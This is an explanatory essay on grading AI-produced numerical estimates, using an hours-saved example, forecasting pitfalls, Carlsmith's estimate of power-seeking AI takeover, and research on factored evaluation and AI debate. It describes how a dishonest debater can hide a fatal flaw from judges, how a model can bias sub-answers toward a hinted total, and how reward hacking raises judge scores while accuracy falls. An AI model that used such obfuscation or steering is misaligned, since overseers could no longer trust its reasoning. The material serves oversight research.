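They still defended accelerating growth, and said they should have given it more weight. They argued that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland gave faster-than-exponential growth a probability of about 90%, though with the horizon plotted against the resources that go into AI instead of against calendar time. He also named the difficulty of choosing the curve's shape as one of the method's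 two biggest limitations.

Lifland's own attempt to choose this value shows how hard it is. He estimated how much harder some increases in the horizon are than others, without looking at what his answers implied for the curve. According to the AI Futures Project, one comparison implied that each doubling is 7% easier than the last, and another implied 30%. In the original formula, the horizon would become infinite after 64 months at 7% and after 15 months at 30%. Past data don't determine the value either. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's data almost equally well. By 2030, one had reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of only a few months.

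### Ranges and formulas that the analysis takes for granted

Sensitivity analysis is limited mainly by its reliance on the estimator's own ranges and formula. Suppose an AI trusts the surveys and gives its half-hour estimate of the daily saving a standard deviation of 0.05 instead of 0.4. The daily saving's share of the variance falls from 98% to 42%, the same as that of daily users, and the total's 90% range shrinks to 2.2–3.9 billion hours. If the true saving is six minutes a day, the total is 0.6 billion hours. Nothing in the calculation would reveal this problem, and models' ranges are often too narrow. A grader should therefore widen the AI's ranges according to its record on seed questions, or set ranges independently and apply them to every answer.

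*What do I make of your Latinorum?* (2012) proposes sensitivity auditing, a broader review that also examines a model's assumptions and how people use its results. *Should statistics rescue mathematical modelling?* (2017) lists some of the rules, which include checking whether a model clarifies an issue or hides it behind mathematics, and exploring "the entire space of the assumptions". According to Saltelli and colleagues, an auditor should also check whether anyone has inflated or deflated the input ranges. An auditor of the hours-saved estimate would ask what justifies a standard deviation of 0.05 when the only evidence is workers' guesses, and whether whoever commissioned the estimate would benefit from a large total. These questions take judgement, so two auditors may well disagree.

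Even with realistic ranges, a sensitivity analysis can only vary the inputs in the formula. A missing factor has a variance share of zero, however much it matters. A grader could vary the four inputs of the hours-saved formula indefinitely without discovering that it omits people who use AI less than daily.

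## How can the structure of an estimate be tested?

The formula itself needs separate tests. The table lists six common faults and a test for each.

| Fault | Test |
|---|---|
| Units that do not cancel | Write a unit beside every number and cancel them |
| A missing factor | List what should contribute to the total before reading the formula |
| Double counting | Look for a person or an hour that appears in two terms |
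| Multiplied averages that vary together | Split the population into groups and repeat the calculation for each |
| A conditional figure used as an unconditional one, or the reverse | Ask which group or situation each figure applies to |
| A shifting definition | Replace each term with its full definition wherever it appears |

The units of the hours-saved estimate cancel. Multiplying employed people by daily users per employed person, days per year, and hours per daily user per day gives hours per year. Suppose the AI had replaced the half hour with 1.9, the number of hours each user saves per week according to the survey by Bick and colleagues. The total would be 11.2 billion, and the grader would find "days per week" left over, because the formula would multiply a weekly saving by a number of days.

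Ordinary units do not distinguish one share from another. If the estimate needed the share of people who use AI daily and the AI instead entered 0.32, Gallup's figure for those who use it at least a few times a week, the units would still cancel. More specific labels solve this, since "weekly users" does not cancel with "hours per daily user".

The main missing factor is the 16% of employees who use AI a few times a week but not daily. If they save half an hour on two days out of five, they add 1.2 billion hours, raising the total from 2.9 to 4.1 billion. The formula may also omit the time people spend correcting the AI's output. If that uses up a third of everyone's savings, the total falls to 2.7 billion. The original total would then have been nearly right despite both omissions, because they almost cancel.

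Correction time is missing from the estimate only if the half hour is just the time AI saves on writing a first draft. In that case, the grader should subtract it. If the half hour is the extra time the work would have taken without AI, as in the survey by Bick and colleagues, it already allows for correcting errors, so subtracting correction time would count it twice.

An AI could also count the daily users twice while trying to include the occasional users. The 32% who use AI at least a few times a week include the 16% who use it daily, so adding a term for all 32% gives 5.3 billion hours instead of 4.1 billion.

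Multiplying averages goes wrong when the quantities vary together across the population. For any two quantities X and Y,

E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y] + Cov(X, Y)

where E stands for the average. Suppose half of all workers have office jobs, 30% of them use AI daily, and AI could save the average office worker 0.9 hours a day. In other jobs, 2% use AI daily and it could save 0.1 hours. The overall averages are still 16% and half an hour, but working through the two groups separately gives 5.0 billion hours, because the people with the most to gain are also the ones using AI. The original formula is correct only if the half hour is the average among daily users. In this example, that average would be 0.85 hours.

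Mixing up conditional and unconditional figures can cause even larger errors. According to the St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity*, an early report on the survey by Bick and colleagues, AI users saved 5.4% of their work hours in November 2024, and all workers, including non-users, saved an average of 1.4%. An AI that applied the 5.4% to everyone would overstate the total almost fourfold. One that multiplied the 1.4% by the share of workers who use AI would understate the total, because the 1.4% already includes non-users.

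The definition of AI also shifts within the hours-saved estimate. Gallup asks about AI in general, while the survey evidence for the half hour is about generative AI. Writing out the definitions shows that the formula multiplies the number of people who use any AI daily by the hours that users of generative AI save. The difference may be small, but the AI should mention it.

### Why people overlook what is missing

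Software can check units, but finding a missing factor requires someone to think of it. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 2012), a chapter first published as a paper in 1978, showed how difficult this is, even for experts.

They used a fault tree, which is a diagram of the ways something can go wrong, for a car that will not start. It had seven main branches: the battery charge, the starting system, the ignition system, the fuel system, other engine problems, mischief or vandalism, and all other problems. Experienced mechanics who saw the full tree imagined 100 cases and estimated how many belonged to each branch. Other mechanics did the same with a tree that lacked three of the branches. They should have put all the cases from the missing branches under "all other problems", but they put only about half of them there and spread the rest over the other branches they could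 see. People who were not mechanics did much worse.

Because the experiment compared two groups of people, it shows that their answers were inconsistent, but not which group was closer to the truth. In a later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, but they still did not fully adjust for the missing branches.

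A grader who reads the AI's formula first can miss what it leaves out, as the mechanics with the shortened tree did. It is better to start by listing who could save time, on which days and doing what, and what could use up the time saved. The grader could combine lists made separately by several people or models. Asking the AI to add a term for "everything else" is not enough, because people tend to make that term too small.

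### How the categories affect the probabilities

How an estimator divides up the possibilities also influences the numbers. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, found that people's probabilities are biased towards an equal split over whichever categories they are shown. Fox and Clemen suspect that people start by giving every category the same probability and then adjust too little.

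For example, if people are asked whether Sunday will be the hottest day next week, they are comparing two outcomes, so an equal split gives Sunday a probability of one half. If they are asked which day will be hottest, they are comparing seven, and an equal split gives Sunday one seventh. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, which repeated a 2003 study by Fox and Rottenstreich, supported the effect but found that it depended on context more than expected.

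Suppose an AI has to estimate what share of the time saved comes from writing, programming, and other work. It believes that writing accounts for 40%, but its answers give 70% weight to its beliefs and 30% to an equal split among the categories. With three categories, it gives writing 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 33%, or 38%. If the question divides writing into emails, reports and presentations, three of the five categories are writing, and the AI gives them a total of 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 60%, or 46%. Fischhoff and colleagues found a similar effect in people, who judged a branch of a fault tree to be more important when it was split.

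These experiments tested people, and models may behave differently. A grader can find out by asking the same model to estimate the same quantity using different categories, in separate conversations so that it can't make the answers match.

### The multiple stage fallacy

Categories can distort a product of probabilities much more than a single probability, because the distortion compounds. Yudkowsky argued in his 2016 post *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* that someone can make almost any event look unlikely by listing enough steps that have to happen first.

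The post's example is an August 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump a 50% chance of getting through each, which multiplies to about 1.6%. By the following March, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put that chance at 74%.

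Yudkowsky identifies three mistakes people make when they multiply the probabilities of a series of steps. They estimate each step without properly assuming that the earlier steps have happened. They forget that there may be other routes to the outcome. And they avoid very high probabilities, so every added step lowers the answer.

A simple model shows how much the first of these can matter. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a candidate is strong, with a 90% chance at each stage, and an 80% chance that the candidate is weak, with a 40% chance at each stage. The chance of passing the first stage is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4, or 50%, the same as Silver's. But the chance of passing all six is

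0.2 × 0.9⁶ + 0.8 × 0.4⁶ ≈ 11%

which is seven times what Silver's method gives. A candidate who has passed four stages is probably strong, and has a 72% chance of passing the last two. Silver's 50% was a reasonable figure for the first stage, but not for the fifth.

Yudkowsky says the other routes mattered less here. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, a later version of the argument, points out that Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid the contested convention that Silver had listed as the sixth, so he didn't need to pass every stage as Silver had described.

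Yudkowsky advises against the method altogether, and cites Jeff Kaufman's blog post on cryonics as an especially bad example. Cryonics means freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later. Kaufman had multiplied the chances of everything that would have to go right. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) replied that his probabilities were conditional, as a footnote had explained, and that he knew of no other plausible route to revival. He had also wanted cryonics to work, and would have signed up if his estimate had been high enough. But he agreed that it is very hard to imagine having already been surprised several times.

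Kaufman's best evidence for the method comes from businesses, which routinely multiply the shares of people who complete each step toward a purchase. He reports that this works much better than guessing the overall rate. But a business can usually measure how many people complete each step, so it doesn't have to rely on middling guesses. Nobody can measure the steps to reviving a frozen person. A former participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, commented that the best forecasters there also multiplied stages all the time. This evidence is more relevant, but it is only one person's recollection.

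*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the opposite mistake, in which listing many alternative routes to an event makes the event look too likely. If ten independent routes each have a true probability of 2%, the chance that at least one succeeds is 18%. Someone who assigns each route 10%, because they are reluctant to go lower, gets 65%.

### The dispute over Carlsmith's estimate

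Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the probability that AI systems would permanently take power from humanity by 2070, destroying most of the future's potential value. The report multiplies the probabilities of six premises, each conditional on the ones before it, and gets about 5%. Nate Soares, a researcher who thinks the risk is much higher, criticised the method in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Carlsmith later described a review by superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. These are the probabilities each gave:

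| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable AI that plans and understands power is feasible | 65% | 85% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 90% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% | 25% |
| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 95% | 5% |
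| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 40% |
| Product | 5% | 69% | 0.2% |

Soares objects that someone who tries to be reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will arrive at a probability near 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the subject. That is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, which made Soares suspect that the number of steps had determined the answer.

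Carlsmith had anticipated this and added a version with three premises. He gave them 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. If he had been keeping each probability close to 50%, the product should have risen towards 12.5%. But he had deliberately made the two versions consistent and said he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises, so their agreement is a weak test. Soares's own figures moved from 77% with three steps to 69% with six, even though he was trying to avoid the fallacy.

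Carlsmith also replied that some claims do require several things to happen. The chance that someone wins the lottery and is then struck by lightning while a shark is eating them should be tiny. He thought an argument should have one step for each separate uncertainty, and that a factor affecting several steps should be its own premise. For example, if society's competence affects both how safely companies build AI and how well governments respond to accidents, an estimator could work out the risk separately for a competent and an incompetent society.

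The two also disagreed about which outcome to break into steps. In Soares's illustration, humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and researchers take safety seriously. Probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% then give a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith objected that survival doesn't strictly require all three. The objection is fair, but it also applies to his own six premises. Carlsmith accepted that catastrophe could happen without all of them, and would have added a percentage point or two to his estimate for this.

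The superforecasters' answers provide some independent evidence. When asked directly for the probability that all six premises are true, they gave 1%, five times the product of their answers to the separate premises. The critics would expect this, but taking medians can also produce such a gap even when every forecaster is consistent. Suppose three forecasters assign two steps probabilities of 90% and 20%, 20% and 90%, and 30% and 30%. The median for each step is 30%, so the product of the medians is 9%, but the median of the forecasters' own products is 18%.

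Carlsmith raised his estimate to over 10% in 2022. He had always said it was unstable, with low and high values for the premises giving anything from 1% to 40%. Neither he nor Soares can show from the formula alone who is right, because they disagree mainly about the world. A grader can at least measure how much an AI's answer depends on the steps by asking for the probability directly, then with three steps and with six, and then for the probability of the opposite outcome. If the answer falls every time the number of steps rises, the grader should not trust the product.

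### When to assume independence

Estimators often do not know how two parts of a formula are related. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) defends the common default of treating two quantities as unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise. This means estimating E[XY] as E[X] × E[Y].

Their main example is twin primes, pairs of prime numbers that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A random whole number up to N is prime with a probability of about 1 / ln N. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent, the number of twin primes up to N is about

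N / (ln N)²

For one million, that is about 5,200. But if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Smaller corrections for other divisors lower the estimate. Together, the known corrections raise it by about 30%.

The same reasoning fails for primes that differ by 1. It predicts just as many of these pairs, and infinitely many in total. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. Christiano and colleagues point out that the method gave the wrong conclusion a probability of 1. Its probabilities allow for chance but not for someone discovering a connection that nobody had noticed. An AI's range for the hours saved has the same limitation.

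Independence is therefore a reasonable default, but an AI should drop it once someone finds a connection. A grader could accept the assumption if the AI states it and no link is apparent, but in estimates about people, a link usually is apparent. For example, office workers are more likely to use AI and probably have more to gain from it, and a candidate who wins four contests is likely to win the fifth.

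Christiano and colleagues also warn that a valid correction can make an estimate worse. In the hours-saved estimate, if the correct total is 2.7 billion, adding the occasional users moves the AI's answer from 2.9 to 4.1 billion, further from the truth, because the answer still makes no allowance for correction time. A grader should still give credit for adding them, because it fixes a real fault.

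### A second route to the same total

A grader can estimate the total in a different way to look for faults that nobody has thought of. The grader should choose this second method without trying to match the first answer, use as few of the same inputs as possible, and then investigate any gap between the two estimates.

For the hours-saved estimate, one such route multiplies all the hours that Americans work by the share that AI saves. With 160 million workers and an average week of 34.4 hours, the total is 286 billion hours a year. The early estimate of 1.4% gives

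286 billion × 0.014 ≈ 4.0 billion hours

This is very close to 4.1 billion, the AI's total after adding the occasional users, but the 1.4% dates from November 2024. According to Bick and colleagues, the share had risen to 1.62% by the first quarter of 2025 and 2.16% a year later. Their latest figure, 2.17% for the second quarter of 2026, gives 6.2 billion hours, so the close match was a coincidence produced by an out-of-date number.

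The updated total is about twice the AI's original 2.9 billion, a difference of 0.32 on the log scale. Two differences explain much of the gap. The survey counts everyone who uses generative AI for work, including occasional users, and adding them raises the AI's total to 4.1 billion. The second route also assumes 52 weeks of work a year, while 230 working days is 46 weeks. Using 46 weeks lowers its total to 5.5 billion. The remaining factor of 1.3 could come from differences between the two surveys or from the guesses about how much time users save.

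The two routes share a serious weakness, because the half hour and the 2.17% both rely on workers' guesses. Let c be the log error that comes from those guesses, and a and b the errors that affect only one route. Then

error of the first route = c + a

error of the second route = c + b

difference between the routes = a − b

The shared error cancels out of the difference between the two totals. If workers claim five times the true saving, both totals are five times too high, and they agree as closely as they would without the error. Averaging the totals does little to reduce it. Suppose c has a standard deviation of 0.4, and a and b each have one of 0.1. Either route alone has a typical log error of 0.41, and so does the average of the two, to two decimal places. If the two routes' errors had been independent, averaging would have reduced the typical error to 0.29.

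Disagreement is more informative. With these figures, the gap between the routes should typically be about 0.14, so a gap of 0.32 suggests that at least one formula is wrong. A grader who compared the gap with the much wider uncertainty in each total would have ignored it and might never have noticed the missing occasional users.

To learn about the shared error, the grader needs evidence other than workers' own reports of the time they saved. One option is to calculate how much faster AI must have made people and compare that with an experiment. In November 2024, AI assisted between 1.3% and 5.4% of all work hours, according to the St. Louis Fed. If it saved 1.4% of all work hours, the assisted work would have taken between 26% and 108% longer without AI. The 18% reduction for returning developers in METR's second experiment means the same tasks would have taken 22% longer without AI. That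 is slightly below the survey's range, but the held-back tasks probably made the experiment's figure too low. The comparison gives some reason to think the survey's estimate is too high, but it doesn't show by how much.

Official productivity statistics do not depend on workers' guesses about AI either. ITIF's *Frequent Generative AI Users Report Saving Hours Weekly at Work* (2025) notes that a third of daily users claimed to save at least four hours a week, but that these statistics showed no marked increase. This is weak evidence against the claims, because the surveyed saving rose by only about half a percentage point of work hours between early 2025 and early 2026. Even if the whole increase was real and people used the time to produce more, it would have added about half a point to that year's productivity growth, which is easy to miss among other economic changes. If people used the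 time to take longer breaks, it would have added nothing. The statistics would count against an AI's claim that daily users save several hours a day, but they can't show whether the true figure is half an hour or six minutes.

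## Can judges grade an estimate one piece at a time?

These structural tests require a grader who can follow the whole estimate. The hours-saved formula is easy to follow because it has only four inputs, but an estimate of world electricity use in 2060 might have hundreds, drawn from physics, demography and economics. Factored evaluation gives each step to a different judge, who does not see the rest.

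Grading an estimate one piece at a time rests on factored cognition, the hypothesis that people or machines can do hard thinking by splitting it into small tasks that each require little knowledge of the others. Paul Christiano developed the idea, and the research organization Ought set out to test it. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano apply it to what AI models know. They think it is plausible that much of this knowledge has a supporting argument in which a person could understand every step, even if the whole argument is far too long for anyone to read. The argument doesn't have to match the way the model reached its answer.

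### Why Ought wanted to supervise the process

In its 2022 case for process supervision, Ought called factored cognition the fundamental problem to solve. If someone can break a thirty-year forecast into short tasks that make sense on their own, people can demonstrate and grade those tasks now.

Ought's examples come from fields where people already trust a result because of the reasoning behind it. Archaeologists cannot look up the age of the first stone tools, so they date the sediment around them using iron-bearing minerals that preserve a record of the Earth's magnetic polarity. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying them.

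These examples are a little too favourable, because people had tested many of the components before relying on them. Engineers can test a telescope's parts on the ground, and geologists can compare one dating method with another. The half hour in the hours-saved estimate has no similar record of testing.

Ought's other argument was that a model rewarded for outcomes will eventually learn to manipulate how people measure them, and that this is less likely in a system built from parts with understood roles. Ought also conceded that training a whole system on its results almost always improves whatever those results measure, and that this approach had replaced more structured systems in image recognition and language processing. That is a strong reason to prefer outcomes where they exist, but a much weaker one when nobody will ever observe the total being estimated.

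### Judging film reviews one step at a time

Ought tested factored evaluation in 2020, using reviews by the film critic Roger Ebert. An expert read a review and wrote a claim about it. The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true or at least 90% sure that it was false. The expert then built a "claim tree", with sub-claims supporting the main claim and quotes from the review supporting each sub-claim. A second expert added quotes intended to undermine each step.

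The judges had not read the review, and they judged one step at a time. Some saw a sub-claim with its quotes and estimated how likely it was to be true. Others saw the main claim with its sub-claims and estimated how likely the main claim was if all the sub-claims were true. At least four people judged each step. Ought took a chosen percentile of their answers and passed the step if the result was above a threshold. It accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

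The analysis covered 49 trees, 24 with true claims and 25 with false ones, and Ought collected 2,722 judgments. Judges who saw only the main claim did no better than chance, which confirmed that they could not guess the answers. With the full trees, which had 4.2 steps on average, the results depended heavily on the percentile and the threshold:

| Percentile of judgments | Threshold | Accuracy | True claims accepted | Accepted claims that were true |
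|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 23% | 0.69 | 42% | 91% |
| 1st | 29% | 0.67 | 38% | 90% |
| 25th | 50% | 0.59 | 50% | 60% |
| 50th | 75% | 0.55 | 25% | 60% |

Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 0.51. Ought chose the settings in the first row after seeing the data, to accept as many true claims as possible and few false ones, so 0.69 is probably optimistic. The 1st percentile of a handful of judgments is close to the lowest one, so the best results came from letting a single sceptical judge reject a step. This helped because most judges were too willing to believe what they read. Their average probability was usually above 50% even for false claims.

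The experiment could not show the expected benefit of splitting the argument into sub-claims. A simpler version that attached quotes directly to the main claim reached an accuracy of 0.65 with its own fitted settings, compared with 0.69 for the version with sub-claims. Ought did not consider this difference established.

Using the 25th percentile and a 50% threshold, Ought examined nine false claims that the judges had accepted. In eight of them, the judges had failed to notice that key evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The sub-claims covered the film's politics, its reception and the reviewer's excitement that it was spreading. None of them established that the politics excited the reviewer, who was in fact excited by the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert could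 not point out the gap, because the rules allowed only quotes as rebuttals and no quote could show that something was missing.

Grading the hours-saved estimate involves a very similar step. A judge would assume that all four numbers are right and decide whether their product is the number of hours AI saves US workers. The judge should notice at this step that the estimate leaves out occasional users, but Ought's judges were bad at noticing omissions, as were the mechanics with the shortened fault tree.

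Other faults show up only when two inputs are compared. A judge who sees only the 160 million can check it against Bureau of Labor Statistics data, and one who sees only the 0.16 can check it against Gallup's. Neither would discover that the two sources cover different groups of people. To catch this, a grader could also give judges the inputs in pairs. Four inputs make six pairs, so the grader would need eleven small tasks: four for the inputs, six for the pairs and one for the formula. With 100 inputs, there would be 4,950 pairs.

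The weakest-step rule is also a poor fit for estimates. If judges wrongly reject each sound step 10% of the time, independently of the other steps, they will reject 34% of sound estimates with four steps and 88% of those with twenty. The rule also treats every failure alike, whereas a grader should give more weight to the steps that affect the total most.

Ought called the experiment exploratory and listed several flaws. Its employees knew the experiment's purpose when they wrote the claims, and they chose claims that suited small trees. Many participants judged several steps of the same tree, although Ought tried to avoid this and excluded judgments from people who said that judging other steps had influenced them. Ought also suggested trying something simpler next time, such as arguments about arithmetic.

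John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has objected more broadly that breaking problems into pieces fails in practice. Ought's results give the objection some support, since Ought's experts could not fit all the meaning of even a one-page film review into short quotes. One review conveyed its approval through a whole paragraph of description, in which no single sentence meant much by itself. An estimate is easier to grade in pieces because its formula specifies the pieces and how they combine. But someone still has to judge whether the AI chose the right pieces.

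### Answering the sub-questions separately

A grader can also separate the pieces while the AI is producing the estimate. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested whether separating the pieces makes a model's written reasoning a better guide to how it reached its answer. They had a model from the Claude 1.3 generation answer 1,200 multiple-choice questions in three ways: reasoning step by step, writing and answering sub-questions in one conversation, and answering each sub-question in a fresh conversation without the original question.

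The researchers then tried to bias the answers, for example by having the user suggest one. They also inserted mistakes into the reasoning to see whether the final answer changed. If it did not, the model had probably not relied on that reasoning.

| | Step by step | Sub-questions, one conversation | Sub-questions, separate conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |
| Change in accuracy with a biased prompt (points) | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 |
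| Sensitivity to inserted mistakes | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |

Using separate conversations lowered accuracy by about four points but removed roughly two-thirds of the effect of bias. Writing sub-questions in a single conversation made the bias worse, so separating the conversations seems to have mattered more than splitting the question.

Estimating each input separately makes it harder for an AI to steer the total toward a number the user wants. Suppose a user hints that the total should be around 3 billion hours. An AI that answers everything in one conversation can choose a daily saving that produces this total. A fresh copy of the AI that sees neither the hint nor the other inputs doesn't know which daily saving would do so. A calculator can then do the multiplication, so the AI can't ignore its own sub-answers at the end, which Radhakrishnan and colleagues noted was still possible in their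 method.

The fresh copy lacks the context of the original question, so the sub-question has to state that it concerns US workers who use AI daily, that the answer should be an average over working days, and that time spent correcting the AI's output counts against the saving. If it omits any of this, the AI may give a good answer to a different question. Small models' estimates also became worse when a calculator multiplied their factors, so separating the pieces could make an estimate more honest but less accurate.

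The 2023 results are now mostly of historical interest because models have since become much better at reasoning at length in a single context. Some of the most encouraging work on weak judges does not split the answer. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a model solved mathematics problems, a second copy criticised the solution, and a weaker model read the whole solution together with the criticism and judged whether the final answer was correct. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% when the judge saw no criticism and 77.3% when training used the correct answers.

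The larger benefit was that accuracy no longer fell as training continued. Without a critic, it fell even though the judge's scores kept rising. A critic can therefore direct a judge's attention to one step without hiding the others, which might avoid some of the problems in Ought's experiment. But Kenton and colleagues had to limit the criticisms to 150 words, because in early trials the critic wrote at length and won almost every time. Their judge also only had to decide whether an answer was right, and the researchers could check its decisions because the problems were mathematical.

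### Flaws that nobody can find

The central idea of AI debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, is to have a critic choose what to examine. Two AIs argue for different answers, and each can challenge a step in the other's argument. They then debate that step, breaking it down until they reach a question simple enough for a person to judge without reading the whole argument. This works only if the honest debater can find the flaw in a dishonest argument.

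Barnes and Christiano reported in 2020 that judging one piece at a time often fails. They had people debate physics questions and found that a dishonest debater could construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Both debaters might know the conclusion was wrong without knowing which step contained the error. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Their illustration uses RSA-2048, a number with more than 600 digits that is the product of two large primes. The honest debater says the number has prime factors other than itself, and supports this with a test that can detect such numbers without finding the factors. The dishonest debater picks some number X and makes two claims:

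1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor less than X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor greater than X.

The honest debater knows that at least one claim must be false. But anyone who could reliably tell which one to challenge in every round could use this ability to factor the number, which nobody has publicly done. If the honest debater picks a claim at random, the dishonest debater splits its range into two smaller ones and the problem repeats.

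Suppose the dishonest debater divides the possible factors up to the square root of RSA-2048 into 1,000 ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Exactly one of the 1,000 claims is false. Even if a judge could settle any of these claims, checking ten at random would find the false one only 1% of the time. The other 99% of the time, the judge would see ten correct claims, just as in an honest argument.

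Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would defeat a real debate, because the honest debater could probably explain why searching for factors is much harder than running the test. They were more worried about their physics debates, where honest arguments also depended on many steps. They had written out less than half of the tree for two honest arguments, and each already had about 30 steps. A judge often needed to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side at the final steps, which they thought was probably unreasonable.

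They also gave a general method for building such arguments. The dishonest debater chooses a sub-claim that is about 50% likely to be true if the main answer is wrong, and would support the main answer if true. The debater asserts the sub-claim and its link to the main answer, then defends each in the same way. After enough rounds, any one step is very unlikely to be false, even though the conclusion is false.

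Estimates have a similar weakness. Suppose an AI expands the hours-saved formula into a product of 30 factors and each is 5.5% too high. A judge who checked the factors one at a time with a tolerance of 10% would accept all 30, but the total would be about five times the true value because the error is spread across every factor.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) no longer requires the debater who looks for mistakes to find them. The prover, Alice, gives an answer and breaks it into sub-claims. The estimator, Bob, only assigns a probability to each one. Alice then picks a sub-claim whose probability she says is wrong and states whether it is too high or too low. The next round is about that sub-claim, and in the last round a person judges the claim that remains.

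Each round also tests whether Bob's new probabilities are consistent with his previous one. If they are inconsistent in the direction Alice predicted, she gains and Bob loses the same amount. If she predicted the wrong direction, she loses. The stakes rise every round, so an honest Alice who eventually exposes a false probability gains more than she lost earlier.

Suppose an argument needs all five of its sub-claims to be true, but exactly one is false and neither debater knows which. Bob can be certain that the conclusion is false and still give each sub-claim an 80% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, but Bob's probability for it is only 20 percentage points too low. If she hides the flaw among five more sub-claims in the next round, his error shrinks to 4 points. Her reward depends on the size of that error, so she gains very little by hiding the flaw.

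But a dishonest Bob could give the same probabilities when all five sub-claims are true. Alice would deserve to win, but she could show only that each probability was slightly too low. The protocol therefore needs a limit on how much small errors in the sub-claims can change the conclusion.

This limit is the stability condition. Suppose the probability that each sub-claim's answer differs from the truth is at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε and however the errors are related,

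P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

A low ρ means that small errors stay small. If an argument needs all n of its sub-claims, ρ is n, because in the worst case no two errors ever occur together, so their probabilities add up.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a drug that counts as effective if most studies support it. If two-thirds support it, a sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. That is a quarter of the supporting studies, so ρ is 4 regardless of the number of studies.

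They prove two main results. First, if Alice can answer every sub-claim correctly and has a stable way to break down the problem, she can guarantee herself an expected reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, where d is the number of levels, whatever Bob does. Second, for any strategy Alice uses, there is a strategy for Bob that limits her average reward to

(share of questions Alice answers correctly) / ρᵈ⁺¹ + a small error

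Lying therefore lowers Alice's reward, even when nobody can find the flaw. Bob needs more computing power than Alice, but the amount is manageable if each step has only a few sub-claims. The bound on the computing power Bob needs grows exponentially with the number of sub-claims per step, and going from four to eight raises it about 8,000-fold.

Only the first result requires stability. If Alice's argument is unstable, Bob can still defeat it when it is wrong, but he may also defeat it when it is right, so the protocol errs towards rejection.

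The 2026 paper corrects the June 2025 original, which had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability using the probability of each sub-claim given the others. The new definition uses each sub-claim's overall probability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the mistake and became co-authors.

In October, the same three and Brown-Cohen published a simpler protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Alice states whether each sub-claim is true, and Bob calculates ρ from the structure of her argument. If ρ exceeds an agreed limit, she loses immediately. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random, favouring those that matter most to the conclusion, and the debate continues from there. If Alice's original answer was wrong, each round has at least a 1 in ρ chance of moving to another false claim, so a debate with d rounds catches her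 with probability at least 1/ρᵈ.

With a ρ of 4 and three rounds, one debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false answer, and repeating the debate 293 times would catch it 99% of the time. By comparison, checking everything would take 970,299 judgments if each claim had 99 sub-claims. Honesty is also the best strategy for both debaters on every individual question. The earlier protocol guaranteed this only on average, and only if Bob could adapt to Alice's strategy.

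### A total that depends on one input

These theorems concern claims that are true or false, so a grader has to turn an estimate into such a claim, for example that AI saves US workers at least 1 billion hours a year. If the employment figure, the share of daily users and the number of working days are right, this claim is true as long as daily users save at least about ten minutes a day on average.

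This argument is as stable as the stability condition can measure, even though the total depends heavily on the daily saving. If the other three inputs are settled, the main claim is exactly as likely as the claim about ten minutes, so an error of 5 percentage points in one probability is an error of 5 points in the other, and ρ is 1. A large variance share for one input also makes a debater's job easy, because there is only one place to look.

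The proofs assume that a person can answer the debate's final question, but nobody can simply say whether AI saves daily users ten minutes a day. Alice would have to break the claim down further.

How she divides the argument determines whether it remains stable. If she divides it into 30 sub-claims that must all be true, ρ is 30. With a 3% chance of error in each, the conclusion has a 60% chance of failing if the errors are independent, and up to 90% if they never coincide. Multiplying 30 numerical factors carries a similar risk, but averaging 30 figures does not.

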